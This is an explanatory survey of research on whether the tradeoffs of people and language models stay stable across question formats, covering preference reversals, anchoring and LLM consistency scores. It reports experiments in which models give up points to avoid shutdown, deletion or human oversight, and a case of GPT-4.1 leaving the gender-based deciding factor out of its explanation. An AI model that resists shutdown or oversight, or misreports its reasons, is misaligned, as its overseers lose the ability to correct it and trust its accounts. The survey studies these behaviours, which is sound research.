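- Independence of irrelevant alternatives checks whether adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, leaves the odds between those two unchanged.

The last three scores varied:

| Model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Independence | β |
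|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
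| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

A model that chose at random in each pair would score about 0.5 on monotonicity and transitivity, so the high scores on these are good evidence of consistent rankings. The continuity scores are much weaker evidence, because a model passes if its preference goes each way at least once along the path. With eight points on a path, random choices would pass 99% of the time.

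A reflexivity score of 0.01 means a model picks the same position 99.5% of the time when the portfolios are identical. An independence score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds between the two original portfolios, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change.

The independence scores are hard to compare because they also depend on the strength of a model's preferences, κ. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score, but its κ is only 0.039, so even the small change in odds caused by the irrelevant option is equivalent to about 4 percentage points of return. Gemma 4 has the worst score, but with a κ of 1.48, its change is equivalent to about 1.8 points. The irrelevant option therefore affects Llama more when the effect is measured in return.

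### Why rankings can be stable when exchange rates are not

A ranking depends only on which utility is higher, so many exchange rates give the same one. Consider three portfolios:

| Portfolio | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6% | 10% |
| Y | 12% | 30% |
| Z | 18% | 50% |

A model with any β between 0.0045 and 0.0066 ranks Y first, X second and Z third. If its β drifted within this range from one question to the next, its choices would never form a cycle. A cycle would require a larger change, such as a β above 0.0066 when comparing X with Y and below 0.0045 when comparing X with Z. Monotonicity is even less informative about exchange rates, because a model with any positive β prefers a portfolio with a higher return and a lower R.

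An exchange rate describes the point at which a model is indifferent between options, and near that point a small influence decides the choice. Dividing α by κ gives the size of the influence from an option's position. On average, listing an option first has the same effect as raising its return by 2.2 percentage points for Qwen 3 14B and 4.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Always listing the riskier portfolio first would therefore make these models seem less risk averse than they are.

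Position bias can decide a language model's choice between two portfolios even when the portfolios differ. In their appendix, Buchanan and Foster count how often the open-weight models picked the same position in both orders. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs with a real tradeoff and in 42% of pairs with equal estimated utility. These results contradict their claim that position bias has no economic consequence because it decides the choice only when the portfolios are identical. Reasoning before answering made the bias larger in all four models tested, and for Llama 3.1 8B, the first position became worth about 14 points of return.

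The exchange rate can also change while the rankings stay consistent. When Buchanan and Foster rewrote the question as a compact table, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, but its transitivity score barely changed, from 0.99 to 1.00.

### Recovering a preference that researchers put there

Researchers usually can't check an estimated exchange rate, because they don't know the true one. Buchanan and Foster created a case where they did. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, meaning that they trained it further, to make its score gaps match the utility function for a β they had chosen. They also penalized position bias and sensitivity to a dominated third option. They then estimated β from pairs that they hadn't used in training:

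| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error | Reflexivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.994 | 0.948 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.987 | 0.800 |

The estimates are 13% too low and 1.3% too high. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the targets are 4.3 and 3.5 reported standard errors away from the estimates. The errors are small compared with the change from the original β of 0.0091 and may come from imperfect training rather than the estimator.

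Earlier versions, trained without most of the extra penalties, matched both targets to four decimal places, but their independence scores were only 0.36 and 0.59. An observer can therefore recover the right exchange rate from pairs of options even if adding a third option would change the strength of the model's preferences.

This was an easy case for the estimator, because the training gave the model the same kind of utility function that the estimator assumes. The new pairs also came from the same kind of portfolio question. Buchanan and Foster didn't test whether the model would take similar risks in other tasks, such as recommending an insurance policy.

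### Training models to be consistent

Andrews proposes training models to be consistent without choosing their preferences. Researchers would generate budget problems, collect a model's answers, and use one minus the efficiency index as a penalty in training. Nobody would need to label the answers as right or wrong. If researchers described the same problem in several ways, the penalty would also apply to choices that change with the wording.

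A similar penalty could apply to beliefs. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance both to rain and to no rain. Someone who bets equal amounts against both is guaranteed a profit of 10% of the total stake. A third penalty would measure how well a model's investments fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function together. Andrews found no published tests of this kind on language models.

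Andrews reports no training experiment. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) ran one in *GARP-EFM*, but they used GARP to produce training data rather than as a penalty, and their model forecasts numbers instead of writing text. They simulated 50,000 shoppers, each facing 50 sets of prices for three goods. At each step, they drew random purchases until one kept the shopper's history consistent with GARP. They then fine-tuned Chronos-2, a general forecasting model from Amazon, on these histories.

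The training made Chronos-2 better at predicting real people's choices. When the model was given 35 investment choices by each of 154 people, its error on the next choice was 31% lower than before the training, and its average error over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices was 17% to 18% lower. The predictions improved for 121 of the 154 people, even though only 20 of them satisfied GARP over all 50 of their choices.

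It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from consistency. Aguiar and Kashaev compared the fine-tuned model with the original, but not with a model trained on shoppers who violate GARP, which might have learned nearly as much about how purchases depend on prices and budgets. The experiment also measured how well the model predicted other people's choices, not whether its own output became more consistent. Aguiar and Kashaev also have doubts about Andrews's penalty, warning that it could affect training in unexpected ways and that the efficiency index is sensitive to how researchers design the test.

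Andrews stresses that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model's preferences are good. A financial adviser that always maximizes its employer's fees has a utility function and can be perfectly consistent.

Consistency in one task also doesn't mean the same preferences will appear in another. When Wang and colleagues gave their models personas, such as an occupation, the efficiency scores never changed significantly. But in games such as dividing money with a stranger, the personas significantly changed the models' decisions in 36% of comparisons. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, four recent models tended to choose the safer of two gambles but priced the riskier one higher.

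## Why do people's inferred tradeoffs depend on how they are asked?

People's inferred tradeoffs depend on the question because different ways of asking lead people to give more weight to different attributes. A person may choose one gamble over another, then put a higher price on the one they turned down. Many people also have no tradeoff in mind and have to work one out as they answer. Researchers still disagree about whether enough practice would bring out a single stable preference.

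### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Loss otherwise | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone with one utility function should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But when students had chosen the bet more likely to win, they priced the long shot higher 83% of the time.

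In the second experiment, people stated the most they would pay to play each bet. In the third, 14 students played for real money. After a student named a selling price for a bet, a roulette wheel determined an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise the student played it. This gave students a reason to name what the bet was worth to them, because a higher price could lose them a good offer and a lower one could make them sell the bet for too little.

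These are the rates of preference reversal in each experiment:

| Experiment | Chose the likely bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the likely bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the cases in which people made that choice.

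Random mistakes don't seem to explain these reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which a person truly prefers the likely bet with probability p and sometimes misreports this preference when choosing or pricing. To fit the results, p(1 − p) would have to be between 0.27 and 0.315, but its maximum is 0.25, at p = 0.5. At that value, the model predicts that the two kinds of reversal are equally common, but in the first experiment one kind made up 42.5% of all responses and the other 3.1%.

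One student in the third experiment faced a likely bet with a prize of 400 points and a long shot with a prize of 1,600. According to the Lichtenstein and Slovic interview transcript, he chose the likely bet all three times, but each time he priced it at 400 points and the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550. His answers were steady within each method, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the mismatch between his choices and his prices.

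A trader could exploit him by selling him the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the likely bet, which he prefers, and buying that back for 400. He would lose 150 points each round without ever playing a bet. The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this kind of money pump, and two refused to change anything.

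### Casino players and skeptical economists

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) describes an experiment run by a professional dealer at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Forty-four people finished the game, including seven casino dealers. When players chose the likely bet over the long shot, they still priced the long shot higher 81% of the time. The opposite reversal, in which they chose the long shot but priced the likely bet higher, occurred 10% of the time.

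The casino game also included unfavorable bets, made by swapping the wins and losses of the favorable ones. The long shot now had a large possible loss, and players paid the dealer to take bad bets off their hands. Players who chose the long shot then priced the other bet higher 76% of the time. This rules out the idea that people simply ask high prices to bargain or because they want to keep a bet and play it, since either motive would have raised the price of the long shot. The stakes were modest, though, since most players used chips worth 5 or 10 cents.

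The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit preference reversals, at least as they applied to economics. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* recounts that they listed 13 possible objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Among people who chose the likely bet, 56% of responses were reversals when pay didn't depend on the answers, and 70% when it did. The opposite reversal occurred 11% and 13% of the time, respectively. Other economists raised the payoffs or put the cash on a desk in front of the participant. Reversals became somewhat less common with cash on the desk, but they remained frequent.

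### Cycles or inconsistent prices?

A preference reversal can occur because the person's preferences form a cycle, or because their stated price for a bet differs from the amount of cash they would actually choose over it. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to separate these causes, using an amount of cash between the person's stated prices for the two bets.

Suppose someone chooses the likely bet, but prices it at $3 and the long shot at $6. We then offer $3.50 in cash against each bet:

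| Cash or likely bet? | Cash or long shot? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Long shot | The choices form a cycle |
| Cash | Cash | The long shot's price is too high |
| Likely bet | Long shot | The likely bet's price is too low |
| Likely bet | Cash | Both prices are wrong |

In the first row, the person prefers the likely bet to the long shot, the long shot to the cash, and the cash to the likely bet. In the second, they say the long shot is worth $6 but give it up for $3.50.

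Only 10% of the reversals involved a cycle. Nearly two thirds came from pricing the long shot too high, meaning only that the price was higher than people's choices implied. Slovic cautions that those choices needn't be their true preferences.

This is a worse problem for anyone inferring weights than a cycle would be, because a cycle would show up in the choices themselves. In the other 90% of reversals, the person's choices among the two bets and the cash were consistent, and their prices also gave a consistent ranking. An observer with only the choices or only the prices would have seen nothing wrong.

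### Prices give more weight to money

The original explanation was that people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downward too little. One student, whose chance of winning was 7 in 36, defended his price by pointing out that it was less than half the prize.

In the second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible loss affected people's choices but had no such effect on their prices. People chose the likely bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, and 34% when it had the smaller one. The ratio between the two prizes correlated with which bet people priced higher (0.55) but not with which they chose (−0.03). An observer who saw only the choices would have concluded that people hardly cared about the size of the prize, at least among bets with equal expected values.

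Later work generalized this into a hypothesis called scale compatibility, which holds that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize has more influence on a price than on a choice. Slovic and two colleagues tested this by replacing some cash prizes with things like a week of free movies or a dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, so compatibility seems to explain a good part of the effect but not all of it.

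The hypothesis also predicts reversals when there is no risk. In the 1990 study, people choosing between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years took the earlier payment 74% of the time. But when they stated the smallest immediate payment they would accept in place of each, they put a higher value on the later one 75% of the time.

We can convert both answers into an exchange rate between money and time. If people discount money at a constant annual rate r, the two payments are equally good when

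1,600 / (1 + r)^1.5 = 2,500 / (1 + r)^5

which gives r = 13.6%. Most people's choices therefore imply a discount rate above 13.6%, and most people's prices imply one below it. A government that used such answers to decide how much to spend on future benefits could get either result.

### Choosing and matching

A matching question leaves out one number and asks people to fill it in so that two options are equally good. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) compared this with choosing. One of their problems concerned two road-safety programs:

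| Program | Deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

Program X prevents 70 more deaths and costs $43 million more, so it is the better program for anyone who values preventing a death at more than

$43 million / 70 = $614,000

When people chose between the programs, 67% picked X, which costs $43 million more than Y and prevents 70 more deaths, or about $614,000 per death. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. Someone who filled in $30 million as the cost of X, for example, would pay at most $18 million more for X than for Y, or about $257,000 per death prevented, so they would prefer Y at X's actual cost of $55 million. Only 4% of the answers to these matching questions favored X. The median value of preventing a death was therefore above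 $614,000 in the choice task and below it in the matching task.

The contingent weighting model explains this by giving each task its own weights:

U = α_task · f(x) + β_task · g(y)

Here x and y are the two attributes, and f and g convert them into value. f and g stay the same across tasks, but the ratio of α to β changes. If x is the attribute that people consider more important, such as lives, the ratio is higher in choice than in matching. Tversky and colleagues call this the prominence effect. Someone who has to choose can do so on the principle that lives are more important than money, but they can't use that principle to work out what number to fill in.

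In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020), people filled in how many male patients one project would have to save to be as good as another project that saved female patients. About nine in ten gave an answer that valued men and women equally. When these people then had to choose between the two projects, over 80% chose the one that helped women.

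That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because people who value two projects equally may still have a way of breaking ties. But fitting a random utility model to these choices would give the wrong tradeoff. Suppose utility, measured in units of noise, rises by one for each unit increase in the logarithm of the number saved. An 80% choice rate at equal numbers then implies that saving one woman is worth as much as saving four men, though most of these people had just answered that the rate was one to one. The small-improvement test would help, since people who were only breaking ties would switch to the men's project once it saved a few more patients.

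Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992) disagree with the contingent weighting model because they think people value prizes and probabilities the same way in every task but combine them by a different rule in each. For example, a person might add the two when rating how attractive a bet is and multiply them when pricing it. Adding makes an extra 10 percentage points of probability worth the same whatever the prize, while multiplying makes it worth ten times as much when the prize is ten times as large. If Mellers and colleagues are right, estimating new weights for each task isn't enough, because the formula has to change too.

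### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

People can also give answers that look like a stable preference but depend on an irrelevant number. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, had MBA students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price. The students then stated whether they would buy various products at that price, and the most they would pay for each. Here are the average amounts for two bottles of wine:

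| Last two digits | Average wine | Rare wine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $11.73 | 1.36 |
| Highest fifth of students | $27.91 | $37.55 | 1.35 |

The arbitrary number roughly tripled the exchange rate between wine and money but barely changed the rate between the two wines. An observer who compared only the two wines would find stable tradeoffs.

In another experiment, people listened to an unpleasant noise and then considered whether they would hear it again, one group for 10 cents and the other for 50 cents. Both groups then named the payment they would need for different lengths of noise. Both asked for more when the noise was longer, but the 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. The first answer was arbitrary, and people kept their later answers consistent with it.

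Ariely and colleagues conclude that demand curves, which show how much people buy at each price, needn't reveal true preferences. But in 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak anchoring for common goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) and found an effect about half the original size.

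Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) dispute that this second replication failed. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, they argue that its results were entirely consistent with the original. An imprecise estimate can be half the original and still be compatible with it, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the result. Together, the replications suggest that arbitrary numbers can change valuations, but that we shouldn't expect a threefold change.

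### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

Slovic takes preference reversals as evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering. On this view, the method of asking helps produce the answer, and a person may have no exchange rate between lives and money before being asked.

In 1996, Plott proposed an alternative, the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people do have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Their first answers to an unfamiliar problem are impulsive. With incentives, repetition and feedback, their choices become stable and reflect what they want. In most experiments on preference reversals, people face unfamiliar gambles only once or a few times, so the results would mainly reflect the impulsive stage.

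There is good evidence that experience can remove reversals. Slovic acknowledges that Chu and Chu in 1990 and Cox and Grether in 1994 eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Reversals still occurred in a 1986 study by Knez and Smith in which people could trade the bets, so trading alone wasn't enough.

But removing a reversal doesn't show that people found a preference they already had. The student who lost 150 points a round could stop his losses either by cutting his price for the long shot to below 400 points or by choosing the long shot from now on. Either change would make him consistent, which is all he needs to escape the money pump, but the two changes imply opposite rankings of the bets.

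A better test is whether people who start with different exchange rates end up with the same one. The noise experiments suggest they don't, because Ariely and colleagues found that the effect of the arbitrary number didn't fade as people gained experience with the noise. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that people in repeated auctions moved their bids toward the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. If those prices can raise or lower a person's valuation, the market is partly shaping the preference.

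The discovered preference hypothesis is more plausible for tradeoffs that people make often and whose results they experience. A commuter who has often taken both the fast, expensive train and the slow, cheap one has had a chance to learn how much the saved time is worth. Hardly anyone gets such feedback on the value of preventing a traffic death.

### Consistency within one method

Some ways of asking make inconsistency almost impossible to see. If a person states one price for each bet, the preferences those prices imply can't form a cycle, because numbers always have an order. Even random prices would pass a test of transitivity. Repeating the question is a stricter test, but the student who gave the same ranking three times by each method passed it. A third test is whether people value better goods more, and wine drinkers with a high anchor would pass because they value the better bottle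 more.

A stable weight should stay the same when the method of measuring it changes. One way to check this is to estimate weights from choices and use them to predict prices or matching answers. Weights estimated from the road-safety choices would have failed this check badly, because they wrongly predict that most people's matching answers favor program X. Language models can be tested the same way, and they show comparable effects.

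Agreement between two methods is more convincing if the methods don't share a bias. Buying and selling prices are both in dollars, so both may give too much weight to a bet's prize. Agreement between prices and choices is better evidence, because they differ in both units and task. If the methods disagree and there is no independent reason to trust one of them, the observer has a range of exchange rates. If the aim is only to predict behavior, it makes sense to use the method that most resembles the decision being predicted, such as choices to predict what a shopper will take from a shelf, or prices to predict what a seller will ask.

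## Do language models' tradeoffs change with context?

Language models' tradeoffs often change with context, sometimes enough to reverse a typical choice. But many experiments that show this also change what a model can infer about the outcomes or about the person it is choosing for. An agent with one fixed utility function would respond to such information too. Effects from details that carry no information are better evidence of unstable tradeoffs, but fewer experiments measure them cleanly.

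### A treat or a routine purchase

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) had 12 models choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. It used 100 products, such as a chef's knife, and put a short cue about the purchase before each question. Some cues suggested buying for pleasure and others for a practical purpose, while the products and prices stayed the same.

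Every model chose the premium product more often with the pleasure cues, on average more than twice as often. Describing the purchase as a treat after earning a small reward had the largest effect. It raised premium choices by 248% compared with calling the purchase ordinary and practical, which would raise a rate of 20% to about 70%. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised premium choices by 36%.

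Most of these cues give evidence about what the buyer wants. Someone who wants a treat probably cares more about quality, and a shopping assistant would be worse if it ignored this. The gift card cue had the smallest effect, and it comes closest to a pure change of context because the buyer keeps any unspent balance either way.

More premium choices don't necessarily mean a new exchange rate between price and quality. In the framework that Sun and colleagues use, the premium product's advantage is

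α_Q(q₁ − q₀) − α_P(p₁ − p₀)

where q is quality, p is price and the subscript 1 marks the premium product. The exchange rate is α_Q/α_P. A cue might change this ratio, or it might just add a constant in favor of whatever is premium. To find out, Sun and colleagues varied the prices and qualities in another 132,000 questions and estimated both sensitivities for ten of the models.

Research on people predicts that pleasure cues make them less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. The models showed both changes in 26% of model-cue combinations and the reverse of both in 12%. In the other 62%, both sensitivities rose or both fell, so the exchange rate between price and quality could have moved in either direction.

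The cues also affected choices about other products. When asked a question without a cue, the models tested chose the premium product 49% of the time after seeing eight example purchases with practical cues, and 74% after eight with pleasure cues. More capable models weren't reliably less sensitive to the cues. Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B, and reasoning before answering increased the cues' effect in two of four Qwen models.

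### The same game with a different story

In the dictator game, one player offers another a share p of a pot of money. If the second player rejects the offer, the first keeps the whole pot, so a player who wants only money should offer nothing. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave this game to ten open-weight models in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They then retold it as a currency trade, in which a trader can offer to sell a position at a discount of p and gets the full market price if the buyer refuses. The most profitable discount is again zero.

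Most models offered close to half in at least some versions of the plain game. Offers generally moved toward zero as the story became more technical and the other party more anonymous. In the currency versions, the offers of both Llama 4 models fell to zero.

We can ask how much the models' weights would have to change to produce this. Cook and colleagues assume that the value of an offer of up to half the pot is

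(1 − p) − α(1 − 2p)

where α is the weight on inequality. Offering one more percentage point costs 0.01 and reduces the inequality penalty by 0.02α. The best offer is therefore half the pot if α is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. An agent with α close to 0.5 could switch between these extremes after a tiny change in its weight. But for Llama 4 Scout, Cook and colleagues estimated an α of about 2.6 in the plain game, so it would have to fall by more than 80% before the best offer became zero. That estimate is very imprecise.

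The two stories have the same payoffs for the first player, but the money goes to another player in one and to a financial institution in the other. A model that consistently gives weight to equality between people could still give the institution nothing. Some models also recognized the plain game. Phi 4, for example, justified an offer of 40% by saying that offers of around 40% to 50% are commonly accepted in game theory. Cook and colleagues think the new stories worked partly by making the models less likely to draw on this knowledge.

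A closer comparison keeps the game and changes only the model's role. These are the estimated offers when the researchers didn't ask for a reason:

| Model | Advises Player A | Is Player A, first-person wording | Is Player A, third-person wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
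| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |

An adviser should put the client first, so low offers in the first column are reasonable. The gap between the last two columns is harder to explain, since the model makes the offer in both. One difference is that the first-person wording makes the user the other player. We might expect an assistant to be more generous to its user than to a stranger, but the two Mistral models offered the user much less.

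### Wording and response format

In a small experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose which of two tasks they would rather do. The twelve tasks included inventing a deep-sea creature, designing a lethal virus and doing nothing. The models answered either in free text or in a structured format that forced them to pick one. A Bradley–Terry model converted their choices into a rating for each task, with doing nothing fixed at zero.

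Each task's rating had the same sign in both formats, so the format never changed whether a model preferred a task to doing nothing. But some ratings differed in size by more than the statistical uncertainty. Some of the difference arose because both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could answer freely.

A model's ratings may differ between formats only because its choices are less noisy in one of them, even if its tradeoffs are the same. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels and avoided this problem by dividing each model's weight on review scores by its weight on price. The result is what the model would pay for one more review point. For a $250 room, this ranged from $68 to $1,071 among the 20 models with good estimates.

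When Kireyev reformatted the questions for some of the models, the dollar amounts they would pay for quality shifted but their ranking stayed the same, so an observer could rely only on the ranking. Reusens and colleagues' estimates of willingness to pay, which came from hotel questions, also varied widely when the questions were paraphrased.

Wording can matter even more when neither option is clearly better. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities, using 50 paraphrases of "Which of these do you prefer?" All the models shared some preferences, such as picking the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. Other preferences appeared with some paraphrases and disappeared with others. Blumer and colleagues usually found no obvious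 reason for these changes, although asking which item the model would "select first" might favor names early in the alphabet.

These paraphrases barely change the outcomes, so they provide some of the cleanest evidence that wording matters. But nothing is at stake in these choices. If a model has no reason to prefer 417 to 286, the wording can determine its choice without leading to an outcome it values less.

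*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several rankings predict a model's pairwise choices, such as which of two jokes is funnier, better than one ranking does. The prompts varied in wording and sometimes gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. If the model's preferences depend on wording, this variation may be one reason a single ranking wasn't enough, though a model could also judge different jokes by different standards under one wording.

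### Raising the stakes

Other experiments vary the outcomes themselves to see whether a model's choices change. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told eight models to maximize their points in a game where picking 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five scenarios, picking 3 also brought a penalty: shutdown, a chance of deletion, human oversight, less computing power or restricted capabilities. In the sixth, picking 2 gave the model free time. The penalty or reward ranged from 0 to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each of the 11 levels.

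They sorted the 48 combinations of model and scenario into four categories. The first three all require a statistically significant effect of the stakes:

| Category | Size of the effect (Cohen's d) | Pattern | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Above 0.8 | Gradual | 1 |
| Threshold | Above 0.5 | Gradual or a sudden switch | 4 |
| Weak | Above 0.2 | Any | 17 |
| No tradeoff | Failed the other tests | Any | 26 |

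Mikaelson and colleagues count only the first two categories, which contain five combinations, as meaningful coherence. In one combination, Claude Opus 4.1 gave up a point to avoid any chance of deletion. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a point only when the chance of deletion reached about 50%.

The count of five is probably too low, because both patterns require that the share of choices never move the wrong way between neighboring levels. Suppose a model's true chance of picking 3 falls evenly from 95% to 5%. With 50 answers per level, random variation would cause at least one step in the wrong direction more than 70% of the time, which would put the model in the weak category. All 17 combinations in that category had effects above 0.5 and failed only because of their pattern. In 11 of them, the share of the model's main choice varied by more than 70 percentage points.

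The 26 combinations with no tradeoff aren't necessarily incoherent either. In 14 of them, the share didn't change between levels. A model with stable priorities would behave this way if it always put the stated goal of maximizing points first, or if it cared about shutdown but valued avoiding it at less than one point. To distinguish these two cases, researchers would have to vary the points as well as the threat.

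Refusals could also hide a tradeoff, because the shares count only answers of 1, 2 or 3. A model might pick 3 all 50 times when there is no threat, then pick 3 ten times and refuse to answer the other 40 times at the highest threat level. Its share of 3s would be 100% in both cases, even though it picked 3 far less often under threat.

Mikaelson and colleagues also repeated the game after telling the models that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed. GPT-4o now gave up a point to avoid oversight above about level 4, down from about level 7, even though oversight could no longer affect later rounds. For GPT-5, the effect of capability restrictions was no longer significant, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it had been protecting its future score. But the smaller sample explains most of the loss of significance, since the final-round test had only a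 fifth as many answers and the estimated effect fell only from 0.20 to 0.16.

### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in concrete scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions and several scenarios for each, then measured how often a model's answers favored a given principle in each setting. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

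Some of these gaps are consistent with stable tradeoffs. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then said that a self-driving car should swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the answer about two people as a deviation. But one fixed exchange rate explains both swerving answers. If killing one person by swerving counts as much as letting three people die, swerving into one person is acceptable (3 against 5) and swerving into two is not (6 against 5).

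Other general questions, such as whether people put attractiveness before financial success when choosing partners, aren't about the model's own preferences. GPT-4.1 answered yes to that question, then made choices as two characters, Peter and Kate, who have the same income and are equally attractive. It chose the more attractive partner for Peter and the higher earner for Kate. When asked why, its explanation cited compatibility and long-term stability but not gender. This is evidence that the model applied a gender stereotype and left the deciding factor out of its explanation. It isn't clear that the model's own tradeoffs changed, since it was playing two different people.

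The gap between a model's principles and its choices also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, twice for each of 24 models, once from the model's abstract comparisons of the values and once from its choices in moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in both, but about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions.

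Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to near zero or below for many models. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers from the rankings, so these results rest on the few firm choices that remained. Still, the models were neutral in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons. Part of the apparent conflict may therefore come from forcing models to rank values that they have no settled way to compare.

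### Choosing and rating

Four recent models, mentioned earlier, tended to choose the safer of two gambles but price the riskier one higher, which is the closest counterpart to human preference reversals. Researchers could offer those models a choice between each gamble and an amount of cash between the two prices, as they did with people. The results would show whether the models' choices form a cycle or their prices don't match their choices.

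A model's ratings can also disagree with its choices. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested models that judge recorded speech by scoring one recording at a time or by comparing two. In comparisons, the judges favored speech with richer content 57% to 85% of the time, but they did not consistently score it higher. For individual items, the correlation between scores and comparisons was only 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.10 for SQ-LLM.

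A correlation can be weak without a reversal. Another judge, UniSRM, usually gave a recording the same score with and without added silence, but in direct comparisons it picked a padded version only 7% of the time. Its whole-number scores were too coarse to show this preference.

### Why does context have these effects?

Models may copy human patterns that they find in text. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, measured how much more heavily models weigh losses than gains when deciding whether to accept a coin-flip bet. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. This ratio rose to 1.79 after the model read the abstract of a paper reporting a ratio of 1.96 for people. After it read an abstract reporting 1.07, the ratio was 1.04.

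The instructions told the model to answer using only the information provided, so it may simply have been complying. Another of their experiments had no such instruction and described made-up results instead. Qwen 2.5 weighed losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains when these results showed that people avoid losses, and about 0.94 times as heavily when they showed that people seek gains. The number of participants in the made-up experiment, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference.

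These experiments show that models copy behavior described in the prompt, but not that their usual tradeoffs come from human behavior described in their training data, because Yechiam and Tarabeih didn't vary the training data. In response to the purchase cues, the models bought more treats, as people do, but mostly didn't reweight price and quality as people do, which suggests that any copying is incomplete.

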